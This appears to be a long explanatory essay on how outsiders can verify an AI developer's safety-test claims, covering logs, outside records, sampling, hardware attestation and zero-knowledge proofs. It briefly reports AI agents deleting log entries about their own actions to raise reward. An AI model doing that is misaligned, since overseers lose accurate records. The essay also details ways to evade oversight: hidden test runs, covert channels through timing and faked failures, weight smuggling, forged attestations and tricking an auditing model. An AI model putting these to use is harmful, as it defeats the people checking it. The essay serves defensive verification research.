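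People who design logs concede this, and Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of Agent Flight Recorder. Zhao extends the proof about the operator's own log to logs whose hashes outsiders hold, showing that these logs cannot justify the verdict "supported" either if the operator could leave out an offending action without changing any record outsiders keep.

Log entries can also go missing without the developer intending it. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that ordinary logging software loses records, and that AI agents have deleted entries about their own actions, sometimes without being told to, when doing so raised their reward. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, cites a gateway for AI models whose first audit queue silently lost data in production. An honest developer can therefore have an incomplete log, which makes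 deliberate gaps easier to excuse.

The remedies below go from the weakest to the strongest against a dishonest operator.

### Numbered entries and heartbeats

If log entries are numbered consecutively, anyone who sees entries 3 and 5 but no 4 can tell that one is missing. But the developer assigns the numbers, so it can hide a run by not giving it one.

Numbering log entries is more useful when outsiders hold some of the numbers. Suppose an outside evaluator sends the model 1,000 test questions on 10 April and gets a signed, numbered receipt for each, from 5,001 to 6,000. If the same questions appear as entries 2,001 to 3,000 in the log the developer presents in May, the developer has removed 3,000 earlier entries.

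A *heartbeat* is a record that a system produces at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, provides one in CloudTrail, which logs activity in customers' accounts. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the service signs a digest file every hour with a hash of each log file it delivered. It does this even for an hour without activity, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. If a customer stops and restarts logging, the next digest has no link to the previous one. A developer that rents its machines from AWS therefore can't delete log files or pause logging without leaving a trace.

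CloudTrail records requests to AWS, such as a request to start a machine. It can't show how many tests the developer ran on a machine that was already on.

### A recorder with its own key

An entry is more credible if the system it describes could not have written it. In the *Hearsay* experiment, the hash chain accepted all 28 false records that the software wrote about its own work. Zhao notes that a log kept outside that software flagged all of them.

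The outside recorder needs a signing key that the recorded system does not hold, because otherwise that system could write the entries itself. As with witnesses, if the developer's own security team runs the recorder and holds the key, this protects against a misbehaving AI agent or a dishonest testing team, but not against the company's management.

Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a firm's agent sends emails through a mail gateway. The agent's signed log passes every check and shows three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's records show four. An auditor should check the log and the gateway's records against each other in both directions, to find emails missing from the log as well as fabricated entries in it. But the gateway recorded only the account that sent the fourth email, which a person could also have used, so nobody can tell whether the agent sent it.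 Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message.

The developer in the example could send all its test questions through a server run by an outside evaluator. That server would hold a reliable copy of the questions and answers, but the copy would not show which model wrote the answers. If the server took the name "build 7" from the developer's settings, it would only be recording the developer's claim. To test that claim, it would have to hash the weights file as the machine loaded it, or check the answers against build 7 afterwards. The server also records only the traffic that passes through it, so the log is complete only if the developer has no other way of reaching the model.

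### Receipts for stored entries

A system can lose a log entry after reporting success to its user. Computers usually hold new data in memory briefly before writing it to disk, and a crash before the write erases it. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) argues that a system that responds before storing a record cannot guarantee that the record will survive a crash.

Beshane's prototype checks requests to an AI model against a policy and returns a signed receipt with each decision. The receipt contains the request's identifier, a sequence number and a hash of the record, and shows whether the record had reached the disk. In the fast mode, the prototype answers at once and marks the receipt as not durable. In the safe modes, it writes the record to disk before answering, and if the write fails, it stops instead of leaving a gap in the log.

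On an Apple laptop processor with four tasks running in parallel, the fast mode took a median of 142 microseconds and handled about 27,000 requests per second. The safe modes took 16 milliseconds and handled about 242 requests per second. Adding parallel tasks did not help, because each record had to wait for the one before it.

This slowdown is serious for a busy public service but trivial for a safety test. If the model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each attempt involves 50 actions, the log needs 50,000 entries. At 242 entries per second, writing them all safely takes about three and a half minutes, spread over two weeks of testing.

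Shaw tested whether such a design still logs every decision it returns when components fail. The system decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, and it returns the decision only after storing it in a hash chain. Shaw caused 13 kinds of failure by crashing, freezing, slowing or disconnecting components, or by filling the storage. The client program kept its own list of the decisions it received, and Shaw compared this list with the chain after each run. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision the client received was in the chain.

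Shaw then changed one database setting so that the system answered before the record reached the disk, and crashed the database five times. The database lost the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each crash. Every hash chain still verified, as happened when Zhou cut entries off the end of a log.

The same experiments show that a log can also record decisions about actions that never ran. In 287 cases the system recorded a decision but the client got no answer, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A client that acts only if it gets an answer in time would not have carried out those actions, although the log shows them as decided. Shaw concludes that an auditor cannot treat a recorded decision as proof that the action ran. To know what ran, the auditor also needs a record from the place where the action took effect.

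The operator also has to choose what happens when the log is unavailable. The system can refuse the action, or let it go ahead and leave a marker showing that it ran without a recorded decision. Shaw's system lets the action go ahead by default. For a hazardous-capability test, refusing is the better choice, because a delay does little harm and an unlogged attempt undermines the evidence.

Shaw assumes an honest operator. At times no signed checkpoint yet covered several hundred of the newest entries, so a dishonest operator could have deleted them. Beshane likewise leaves out the case where an operator restores an older copy of the whole log, and says that the prototype cannot prove which model ran. A receipt helps against a dishonest developer only if someone else holds it. An outside evaluator with 1,000 receipts can demand the 1,000 matching entries. But when the developer runs the test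 alone, its program collects the receipts and can discard them along with the log.

### Records that the operator cannot reach

The best evidence that a log omits something is a record that somebody else made for their own reasons. The table lists some records that might reveal the three hidden runs.

| Outside source | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's bill | Enough processor hours for four runs | Runs on the developer's own machines, or under another project's name |
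| The electricity company's meter | Heavy computing when the log shows none | One test in a data centre that is always busy |
| An outsider's record of network traffic | Test questions and answers passing by | Work that stays inside the building |
| A counterparty's copy, such as an evaluator's list of the questions it sent | Each question that is missing from the log | Tests that the developer ran alone |

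If the outside source is too long to compare in full, the verifier can draw a random sample from it. Suppose a fraction *f* of its events are missing from the developer's log. An event drawn at random is in the log with probability 1 − *f*. If the verifier draws *n* events independently, all of them are in the log with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one gap is therefore

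1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Share of events missing | 30 draws | 100 draws | 300 draws | 3,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

The verifier needs about 3/*f* draws to have a 95% chance of finding a gap that covers a fraction *f* of the messages, however long the log is. Wijk and colleagues traced 100 messages in their 2026 inquiry at OpenAI. With that many draws from an independent source, a verifier would still miss a 1% gap more than a third of the time.

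Random sampling works well for finding widespread omissions but often misses a few important ones. If the cloud bill lists 10,000 jobs and three of them are hidden test runs, a random sample of 300 has only about a 9% chance of including at least one of the three. The verifier should narrow the list first. If only a dozen jobs used build 7 during those weeks, the verifier can check them all.

The developer must also commit to its log before the verifier draws the sample, for example by sending the root to witnesses. Otherwise it could see which events the verifier chose and then add any missing entries.

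The rule fails completely if the developer supplies the list. A verifier who draws 300 entries from the developer's own log will find all 300, because a run that the developer left out can't be drawn. The formula still gives 95%, but that figure applies only to the runs on the developer's list. The PCAOB, which regulates financial auditors in the United States, warns in its guidance on sampling that auditors cannot rely on confirming recorded customer debts to reveal unrecorded ones. A developer could also remove charges from a cloud bill before passing it on, so the auditor should get the bill directly from the provider.

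When every available log is incomplete, an auditor can use the overlap between two of them to estimate how many actions both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. Suppose one log has 80 of an agent's actions, another has 60, and 48 actions are in both. The first log contains 48 of the second log's 60 actions, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all actions, there were 100 in total. The two logs together contain 92, so about eight are missing from both.

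*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* applies this method to AI agents and finds that it depends on six conditions. When the logs shared exact identifiers, the estimated range included the true number about 95% of the time. This rate fell to 19% when the chance of losing a record depended on the action, and the output showed no sign of the failure. An operator that hides embarrassing actions creates this dependence, so the method is useful for measuring accidental loss but poor at catching concealment.

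### Hashing everything that leaves the building

An independent source would be much more valuable if it covered everything a data centre did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this for international AI agreements, where the operator and the verifier may be rival states.

All fibre-optic cables into and out of the data centre would pass through a gateway. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the originals. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to deliver the matching originals to a secure facility, which checks them and reruns the computation. The sampling rule holds because the verifier draws the sample from hashes that its own equipment made. Cankaya and colleagues calculate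 that 3,200 such challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1% of the records.

The operator might hide messages in parts of the traffic that nobody hashes, such as the connection numbers that computers choose freely. The gateway overwrites these with random numbers that neither side can choose alone. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also releases the traffic on a fixed schedule, which limits messages hidden in the timing.

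The operator, in turn, worries that the verifier's processor might leak trade secrets along with the hashes. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The operator can then recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else was sent. The verifier might still guess the text behind a hash, just as an outsider could guess an unsalted safety limit. If each hash covered a single word fragment from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could quickly find the fragment by hashing all of them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten fragments in each message, or hashing about 100 messages together.

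They estimate, under deliberately wasteful assumptions, that the operator of a data centre with 100,000 AI processors would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Better packing could reduce this by several orders of magnitude. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has built one, and their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second.

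The design assumes that guards and sensors block every other route out of the building, and it does not cover data centres unknown to the verifier. Some hidden messages would also get through, because a model's answers vary slightly for technical reasons and an operator could use that variation to hide about a tenth of a bit in each word fragment. At that rate, an operator running 200,000 processors at full load could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

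The hidden test runs in the example are harder to catch than the theft of a model because the developer needs to get so little data out. A score between 0% and 100% takes about seven bits. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator can send about 13 bits by faking one hardware failure and choosing when an answer breaks off. A developer could therefore run the test secretly inside the building and learn the score from a single interrupted reply. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that catching hidden computation with such small outputs would require other checks, such as accounting for how the processors spent their time.

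Taps inside the building would capture more data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers taps on individual chips, which would be very difficult to install, and taps on servers or racks, which are easier to install but capture less. It suggests recording random samples of the data rather than all of it.

### Recomputing a random sample

A verifier who holds only hashes doesn't know what any of them stands for. The operator can supply a *manifest*, a list of which job produced each stretch of traffic. The operator writes the manifest but can't use it to hide anything as long as the verifier samples from the hashes. Traffic missing from the manifest is suspicious, and the verifier can expose a false entry by rerunning the job.

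Rerunning a job also tests whether the log describes what ran. Suppose the developer logged that build 7 answered question 62 with a particular seed. The verifier loads the weights whose hash the developer committed to on 1 March and asks question 62 with that seed. If a weaker model produced the logged answer, build 7 will almost certainly give a different one. The rerun could take place inside protected hardware, or in a sealed room with one computer from each side and only an agreed verdict allowed out.

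Like rerunning tasks on a beacon's seeds, this works only if the model repeats its answers exactly, and small rounding differences can prevent that. Cankaya and colleagues point out that many current systems already repeat their answers exactly if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same, and that DeepSeek has released software whose results do not depend on the grouping. The operator would have to log the hardware, software and grouping for each job.

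Training a model is much harder to check this way. Each step involves thousands of processors and depends on the step before, so a verifier can't rerun it without the saved state that preceded it. Making every training run exactly repeatable would also slow down honest developers and give them a reason to move their work to machines that nobody monitors.

False alarms are a problem even for answers to single questions. Suppose the verifier makes 10,000 checks a day, and faults and software errors cause 0.1% of honest jobs to fail to match. That produces ten false alarms on an average day. A developer that cheats on 0.02% of jobs adds two more, which nobody would notice. Over 30 days, it would add 60 to an expected 300. Chance usually changes that total by no more than about 35, so the excess would be noticeable.

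The verifier can still catch this developer, but only by counting alarms over a month and knowing how many to expect from an honest developer. A developer that anticipated this could let its equipment fail more often while the verifier was measuring the expected rate, then cheat without exceeding that rate. The parties need to agree in advance how many mismatches they will tolerate and who will investigate any beyond that number.

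The two sides also need to agree on who builds the taps. Proving that a complex chip has no hidden functions is extremely difficult, so Cankaya and colleagues avoid chips that both sides would have to trust. Each side supplies its own processors and watches the other's through the splitters. Both have to inspect the splitters, which contain no electronics. Stock exchanges already use commercial taps to record trades, so a regulator could probably buy most of the parts. But if the developer installs and maintains the taps itself, it can leave one cable untapped, and the verifier again has to take its word.

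In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres but could within a few years of serious effort. States would need special hardware in the data centres and a separate facility that both sides had verified. A single developer needs far less to prove one safety result. An outside evaluator would provide much of the same assurance with existing equipment by recording the questions and answers, rerunning a sample on the committed weights and getting the cloud bill directly from the provider.

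### Signed records for biological design tools

Makers of synthetic DNA have a similar problem. When a customer designs a sequence with AI tools, neither the maker nor a regulator can easily tell whether the aim was a medicine or a weapon. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, suggested in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* that the tools could sign data about the design process and pass it to DNA makers to help them judge a customer's intentions.

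*Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), a proposal published by the research organisation RAND, develops this into a record that would work across different tools. The proposal combines structured records of how a design came about with signing keys bound to hardware. Such a key is meant to stay inside a chip, so an employee who copied all the files could not sign new records on another computer. The signature links a record to a particular machine but doesn't show that the record is true, because the machine's owner could still give it a false, harmless-looking record to sign.

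A user could also do the harmful part of the work in a tool that keeps no records. DNA companies could make this harder by refusing any order without a complete trail, since a design is of little use to someone who can't turn it into DNA. Hidden test runs are harder to prevent because an AI developer can learn a test score without another company's approval.

Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature and see institutions as the greater obstacle. Nobody yet runs the shared infrastructure, the work would burden small laboratories more than large ones, and few organisations have the staff to read the records. They recommend that policymakers design the governance before spending more on the technology, and that groups of DNA companies first try accepting audit trails voluntarily.

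## Running the check on hardware the audited party holds

An outside auditor who wants to confirm that build 7 wrote the logged answers has to rerun build 7. The developer will rarely send out the weights, because anyone who stole a copy could run the model without its safeguards. Transcripts are just as hard to release, since they may contain customers' data, trade secrets or the hazardous instructions that the test was looking for. The auditor therefore has to run the check on a computer that the developer owns and can tamper with. Some processors can certify which program they have loaded, which makes tampering harder. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the computer, but they require much more computation.

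### What the processor signs

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside it. The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks access by the operating system and the *hypervisor*, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia offers similar protection for the graphics processors that run AI models.

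Remote attestation tells a distant verifier what the processor has loaded. For the hazard test it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a test program. The auditor builds it from the source code and computes the hash that the processor should report.
2. On the day of the test, the auditor sends a *nonce*, a random number never used before.
3. The processor hashes the program and its settings as it loads them. This hash is called the *measurement*.
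4. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
5. The auditor checks the signature and its certificate, compares the measurement with the expected hash, and looks for the nonce.

If all of this matches, a genuine processor loaded the agreed program and signed the report after the auditor chose the nonce. The program can also create a key pair in the protected memory and have the processor include the public key in its report. The auditor then encrypts the test questions with the public key, and the program signs the score with the private key, so the developer's staff can't read the questions or change the score in transit.

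The measurement covers only what the processor loaded at the start. The program usually loads a large model's weights from disk later, so it has to hash them itself and include the hash in the signed result. The auditor can compare that hash with the one the developer committed to on 1 March.

On rented machines, the auditor often cannot complete the first step. According to the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the startup software for its protected virtual machines only in compiled form, without the source code. Microsoft publishes the source code for its equivalent but provides no way to match it to the running copy. An auditor can confirm that the machine loaded the version the cloud company intended, but cannot independently check what that version does.

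### An auditor in a box

This hardware can let an AI model read the private records in place of a human auditor. In the "auditor in a box" design, the model runs inside a trusted execution environment, and its weights are public so that both sides can inspect it. The developer and the auditor first sign a plan that lists the input data, the code and prompts to run, and the permitted output. Both use attestation to confirm that the box will follow the plan. The developer then encrypts its records so that only the box can read them, and the auditor receives only the agreed output, such as "yes" or "no".

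*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar use of AI to check treaties, and estimates that this could be feasible in one to four years. A prototype of the auditor in a box already runs on rented hardware, though only with example plans.

The box could limit what an AI company looks for when it monitors its customers. Suppose a company wants to search conversations for attempts to make weapons, and customers worry that it will also search for their political views. The company stores the conversations in a form that only the box can decrypt. When staff submit a search prompt, the box compares it with the published monitoring policy and rejects any prompt the policy doesn't cover. If the policy covers the prompt, the box runs the search and removes personal details before releasing the result. Customers still have to accept that the company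 keeps their conversations.

The box could also repeat an audit after the auditor leaves. During a few weeks with access to the developer's systems, the auditor learns which questions are worth asking, writes one as a plan, and connects the box to the developer's logs. The box then gives one yes-or-no answer a week. That releases 52 bits a year, which is far too little to leak a model's weights but enough to leak a test score, which takes only about seven bits. The auditor has to come back regularly because the developer could disconnect the box from the real logs or do the forbidden work on a machine that the box does not cover.

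In the running example, the auditor might ask whether anyone ran build 7 on the 100 tasks before 1 March. A "no" is weak evidence if the developer chose which transcripts to submit. Under the plan, the box should therefore recompute the log's root from the entries it receives and compare it with the root that outside witnesses signed. The developer then can't leave out a logged entry, though it can still hide a run that it never logged.

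The AI model can also make mistakes. If it raises a false alarm, the developer can appeal by giving the box further records that explain what happened. The box lists every appeal in public, so outsiders would notice a developer that kept resubmitting slightly different evidence until it passed.

Deliberate deception is harder to prevent. Because the weights are public, the developer can experiment on its own copy until it finds hidden instructions that make the model miss a violation. A secret model would be harder to fool, but its builder could use its answers to leak information, for example by making it report a false violation only if the developer used a particular training technique. Requiring three of five models from different suppliers to agree would make such leaks harder.

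### Attesting the criteria along with the model

A verifier who knows that the developer fixed its criteria on 1 March must still confirm that the test on 10 April used them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to do this for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. An agency keeps its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model, but rejected applicants want proof that the agency scored them by the approved rubric.

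When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a *manifest* containing the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt and program, and publishes it in a transparency log. The processor later measures the same four items as it loads them. If an official loosened the rubric for a favoured applicant, the measurement would not match the manifest.

For each application, the agency hashes the original file, removes hidden text that might contain instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned version. The protected program scores the cleaned text and gets a timestamp from an outside authority. It then signs a bundle containing the two hashes, the measurement, the score and the timestamp. An appeals board can use this bundle to check that the agency scored the file the applicant sent, used the approved rubric and did not change the score afterwards.

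The cleaning takes place outside the protected area, so the agency could delete an applicant's best paragraph along with the hidden text. The board would discover this only by cleaning the original file again and comparing hashes. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the manifest, because an agency that maintains it has a conflict of interest. The bundle does not show that the rubric was fair or that the model's judgement was sound.

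An AI developer could use the same design for a safety test, with a manifest that covers build 7's weights, the 100 tasks, the grading program and the 20% limit. Bicakci's proposal builds on earlier work on running AI safety tests inside protected hardware. But the developer could still run the test four times and hand over only the bundle with a score of 17%, since all four bundles would be genuine.

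### Delayed clocks and restored disks

The developer can repeat the test because it still controls everything around the protected program.

| What the owner controls | What it can do | What the verifier can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Stop a run that is going badly and start another | Have an outsider count the starts |
| Scheduling | Pause the program for an hour or a month | Set deadlines by an outside clock |
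| Network | Delay, drop or repeat messages | Put a new nonce in every request |
| Disk | Delete saved data or restore an older copy | Keep a counter or the latest hash elsewhere |
| Time signal | Report the wrong time | Use signed time from outside |

Signed time from an outside server is not enough to enforce a deadline if the developer can pause the program. Suppose the program accepts changes to the limit until noon on 1 March. At 11:50 that day, it requests the time from a Roughtime server and receives a genuine answer. The developer then pauses the program for 40 days. When it resumes on 10 April, the latest time it has is still 11:50 on 1 March, so it accepts a new limit. The nonce in the request does not prevent this, because the answer was fresh when it arrived.

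Some newer processors have a tick counter that the hypervisor cannot alter. The program could use this counter to detect the pause, as long as it checked the counter again after reading the new limit. But the auditor does not need to rely on the program's clock. If the auditor accepts only a limit that an outside authority timestamped before noon on 1 March, the developer gains nothing from the pause. If the auditor sends a nonce at 09:00 and gets the signed reply at 09:02, both measured on the auditor's own clock, the auditor knows that the processor signed it within those two minutes.

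Rollback is a bigger danger for the safety test. A protected program loses the contents of its memory when the power goes off, so it saves its state, encrypted, on the developer's disk. The developer can't read or edit the saved file but can replace it with an older one, which the program will decrypt without error. If the program allows one official run and records that it has been used, the developer can restore the file saved before that run and run the test again.

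Suppose build 7 has a 22% chance of solving each of the 100 tasks, independently of the others. It has about a 28% chance of scoring below 20% on one run. Over four runs, the chance of at least one score below 20% is about 73%.

The usual defence is a counter that can only go up. The program increases it with every save, stores the new value in the saved file, and refuses any file with an older value. Hardware counters tend to be slow and can wear out, and on a virtual machine the counter may be another file that the owner can restore to an earlier version.

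Two research systems, ROTE and Nimble, instead spread the counter over protected programs on several machines. In ROTE, the programs keep one another's counters. In Nimble, they store the hash of the latest saved state and include the client's nonce in their signed answer, so nobody can pass off an old answer as new. As with witnesses, enough programs must answer each time that any two groups of responders share at least one member. If the developer owned all the machines, it could restart them together, and nobody could then prove which saved state was the newest. Outsiders should therefore run some of the machines.

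A single safety test can use a simpler arrangement, in which the program requests a permit from an outside evaluator's server before starting and keeps it only in memory. Every restart then needs another permit, and the evaluator can see how many the developer has used. An honest developer will also need a second permit if its machine crashes, and should have to report the abandoned run.

### Forged attestations

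All of these defences assume that the processor's signed report is genuine. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that let someone with access to the inside of a server get around this protection and, in some cases, forge the reports.

| Attack | Hardware | Equipment cost | What the researchers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Under $1,000 | Forge Intel SGX reports |
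| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4, an older type of memory | Under €50 | Read, change and replay protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Forge Intel reports; extract signing keys from protected programs on AMD machines |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap team extracted the key that signs attestations. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed another attack, Battering RAM. KU Leuven says an attacker with limited access to the motherboard could carry it out without leaving a trace. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM lets an intruder replay encrypted memory, so a start permit may not be safe from rollback even if it is kept only in memory.

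The broadest results come from Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*. They extracted a key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With it, they could sign reports for programs running outside any trusted execution environment. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting an attestation from a different computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. It adds that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating, so a verifier must check the measurements as well as the signature.

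Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption was not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. It said an integrity-protection mode on some newer Xeon processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel (2025) did not change its position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another physical attack, which could run unauthorised code on the chip's security processor. It calls that attack out of scope too, but lists fixes released in December 2025.

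According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot repair the memory encryption in current processors with an update. The weakness comes partly from Intel's decision to give up some protection in its server chips so that they could encrypt as much as a terabyte of memory. Its earlier chips for personal computers protected memory more strongly but could encrypt only 512 megabytes.

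A bank that rents a server from a cloud company may reasonably accept this, because the cloud company's guards keep strangers away from the motherboard. In the example, the guards work for the developer. Months before the auditor arrives, the developer could extract a key from one of its Intel servers, and later use it to sign a report that the agreed program had tested build 7 and scored it at 17%. Even if the test had never run, the signature, measurement and nonce would all be correct, and the auditor would have no reason to doubt any of the six claims.

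The auditor therefore needs to know who has had physical access to the machine. Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some services are adopting: checking that a processor is in a secure data centre, and accepting only listed processors. Intel has also published a way for a machine's owner to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. If the owner is the developer, the statement only confirms that the audited party holds the machine.

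It would be safer to run the test at a cloud company with no stake in the result, or on a server that the auditor buys, seals and keeps under watch in the developer's building. Running the same test at several companies would give better evidence, since one honest company would expose a false result. But each added company would hold another copy of the weights, which increases the risk of theft.

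Some attacks do not need physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which whoever runs the host machine could read and change memory protected by AMD's SEV-SNP and forge SEV-SNP attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released and planned firmware fixes for the affected Zen 5 products, so auditors should insist on corrected firmware. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a finding that the host can infer private data by watching how a protected program uses memory. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance.

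### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The developer could prove, for example, that the weights it committed to on 1 March produce answers that the agreed grading program scores at 17%. It could make this proof on its own computers, because a false proof would fail the verifier's check no matter whose computers produced it.

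The method relies on random questions that a false answer will almost certainly fail. Most of the work in running an AI model is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a prover claims that *C* is the product of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers *r* and check whether

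*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This takes 3*n*² multiplications. For *n* = 1,000, that is three million instead of a billion. If the calculation uses whole numbers and keeps only remainders after division by a prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*, which is about one in two billion for a prime of about two billion.

In this simple check, the verifier sees all three matrices. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover instead commits to the weights and every intermediate result, then answers random questions about them without opening the commitments. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the other main steps. A procedure called *sumcheck* reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds of questions, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For functions that are hard to write as sums and products, the prover shows that each input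 and its output appear together in a table fixed beforehand.

Making these proofs takes a lot of computing time. Xia and colleagues list a system called zkLLM as taking 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 *tokens* (word fragments). A much faster system, Attestable, proves 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The hazard test in the example involved 50,000 actions. If each used 2,048 tokens, proving them all would take zkLLM about 465 days on one graphics processor and Attestable about 22 days. The developer could shorten this by dividing the work among many processors, but frontier models are much larger than the two models measured here.

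Checking a proof usually takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds, but in one system that Xia and colleagues measured, it took 14% to 31% as long as making the proof.

An agent's test also includes things the model did not compute, such as web pages, tool outputs and human graders' judgements. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that no zero-knowledge method can cover every calculation that depends on outside answers, even if the prover and verifier have much more time than the calculation took. But if the outside source signs each answer, an efficient proof is always possible. Evaluators who run the tool server or grade the answers should therefore sign everything they send back.

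### Proving how a model was trained

Developers may also need to prove how they trained a model, for example that they left out forbidden data or stayed below a limit on computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model. The proof fails if the developer uses data outside the committed set, skips a step, changes the settings or exceeds a quota. Existing systems are also slow at proving training. Xia and colleagues report two to four minutes of proving for each step of a light form of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step takes. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) adds that proofs of training generally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

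*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design meant to overcome both problems for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the procedure. During training, the developer's processors hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and independent devices hash the traffic between machines. The auditor later picks steps at random, and the developer reruns each one and proves that the rerun matches the hashes, without showing the auditor the data or the procedure.

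The design saves work by proving only samples. If at least 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 of them at random has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing all the wrong ones. Proving one step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would still take about seven hours on 1,024 graphics processors, at the speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume. The developer would prove only a few steps.

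The paper estimates that the hashing and other changes would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the processors repeat their calculations exactly. This cost estimate is based on measurements of a much smaller model on eight processors. By comparison, an earlier estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Nobody has built the whole system. The paper lists thirteen open problems and estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

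| Area | What remains to be solved |
|---|---|
| Proofs | (1) A faster check for multiplying matrices with rounded numbers; (2) a cheaper proof of each multiplication; (3) a proof of *backpropagation*, the calculation that adjusts the weights, for a model with at least a million parameters |
| Repeatable calculation | (4) An exactly repeatable version of the slowest training operation that costs under 5% in speed; (5) one specification that works for different makers' chips |
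| Outside evidence | (6) An open-design network tap that hashes 400 gigabits per second; (7) a fixed way to match network traffic to the model's calculations; (8) a way to observe traffic inside a single machine; (9) a test that distinguishes hardware faults from cheating |
| Other kinds of training | (10) Models that use only some of their parameters for each token; (11) reinforcement learning; (12) training spread over several data centres |
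| Tools | (13) A converter from ordinary training code to the committed description |

The first problem is that AI processors round their results, and the matrix check above adds the numbers in a different order. This changes the rounding, so the check would reject honest work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the third problem the riskiest, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the method. The tenth and eleventh may matter more in practice, since many leading models use only some of their parameters for each token, and developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training. Even if all thirteen were solved, the developer would still have to let an outsider observe its network. Otherwise it could prepare a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place.

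### Fixing the model before choosing the test

A valid proof can still certify a bad model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a model's accuracy, fairness or protection of privacy. Many of these schemes let the company see the audit data before it commits to its model, so it can build one that behaves well on that data and badly elsewhere.

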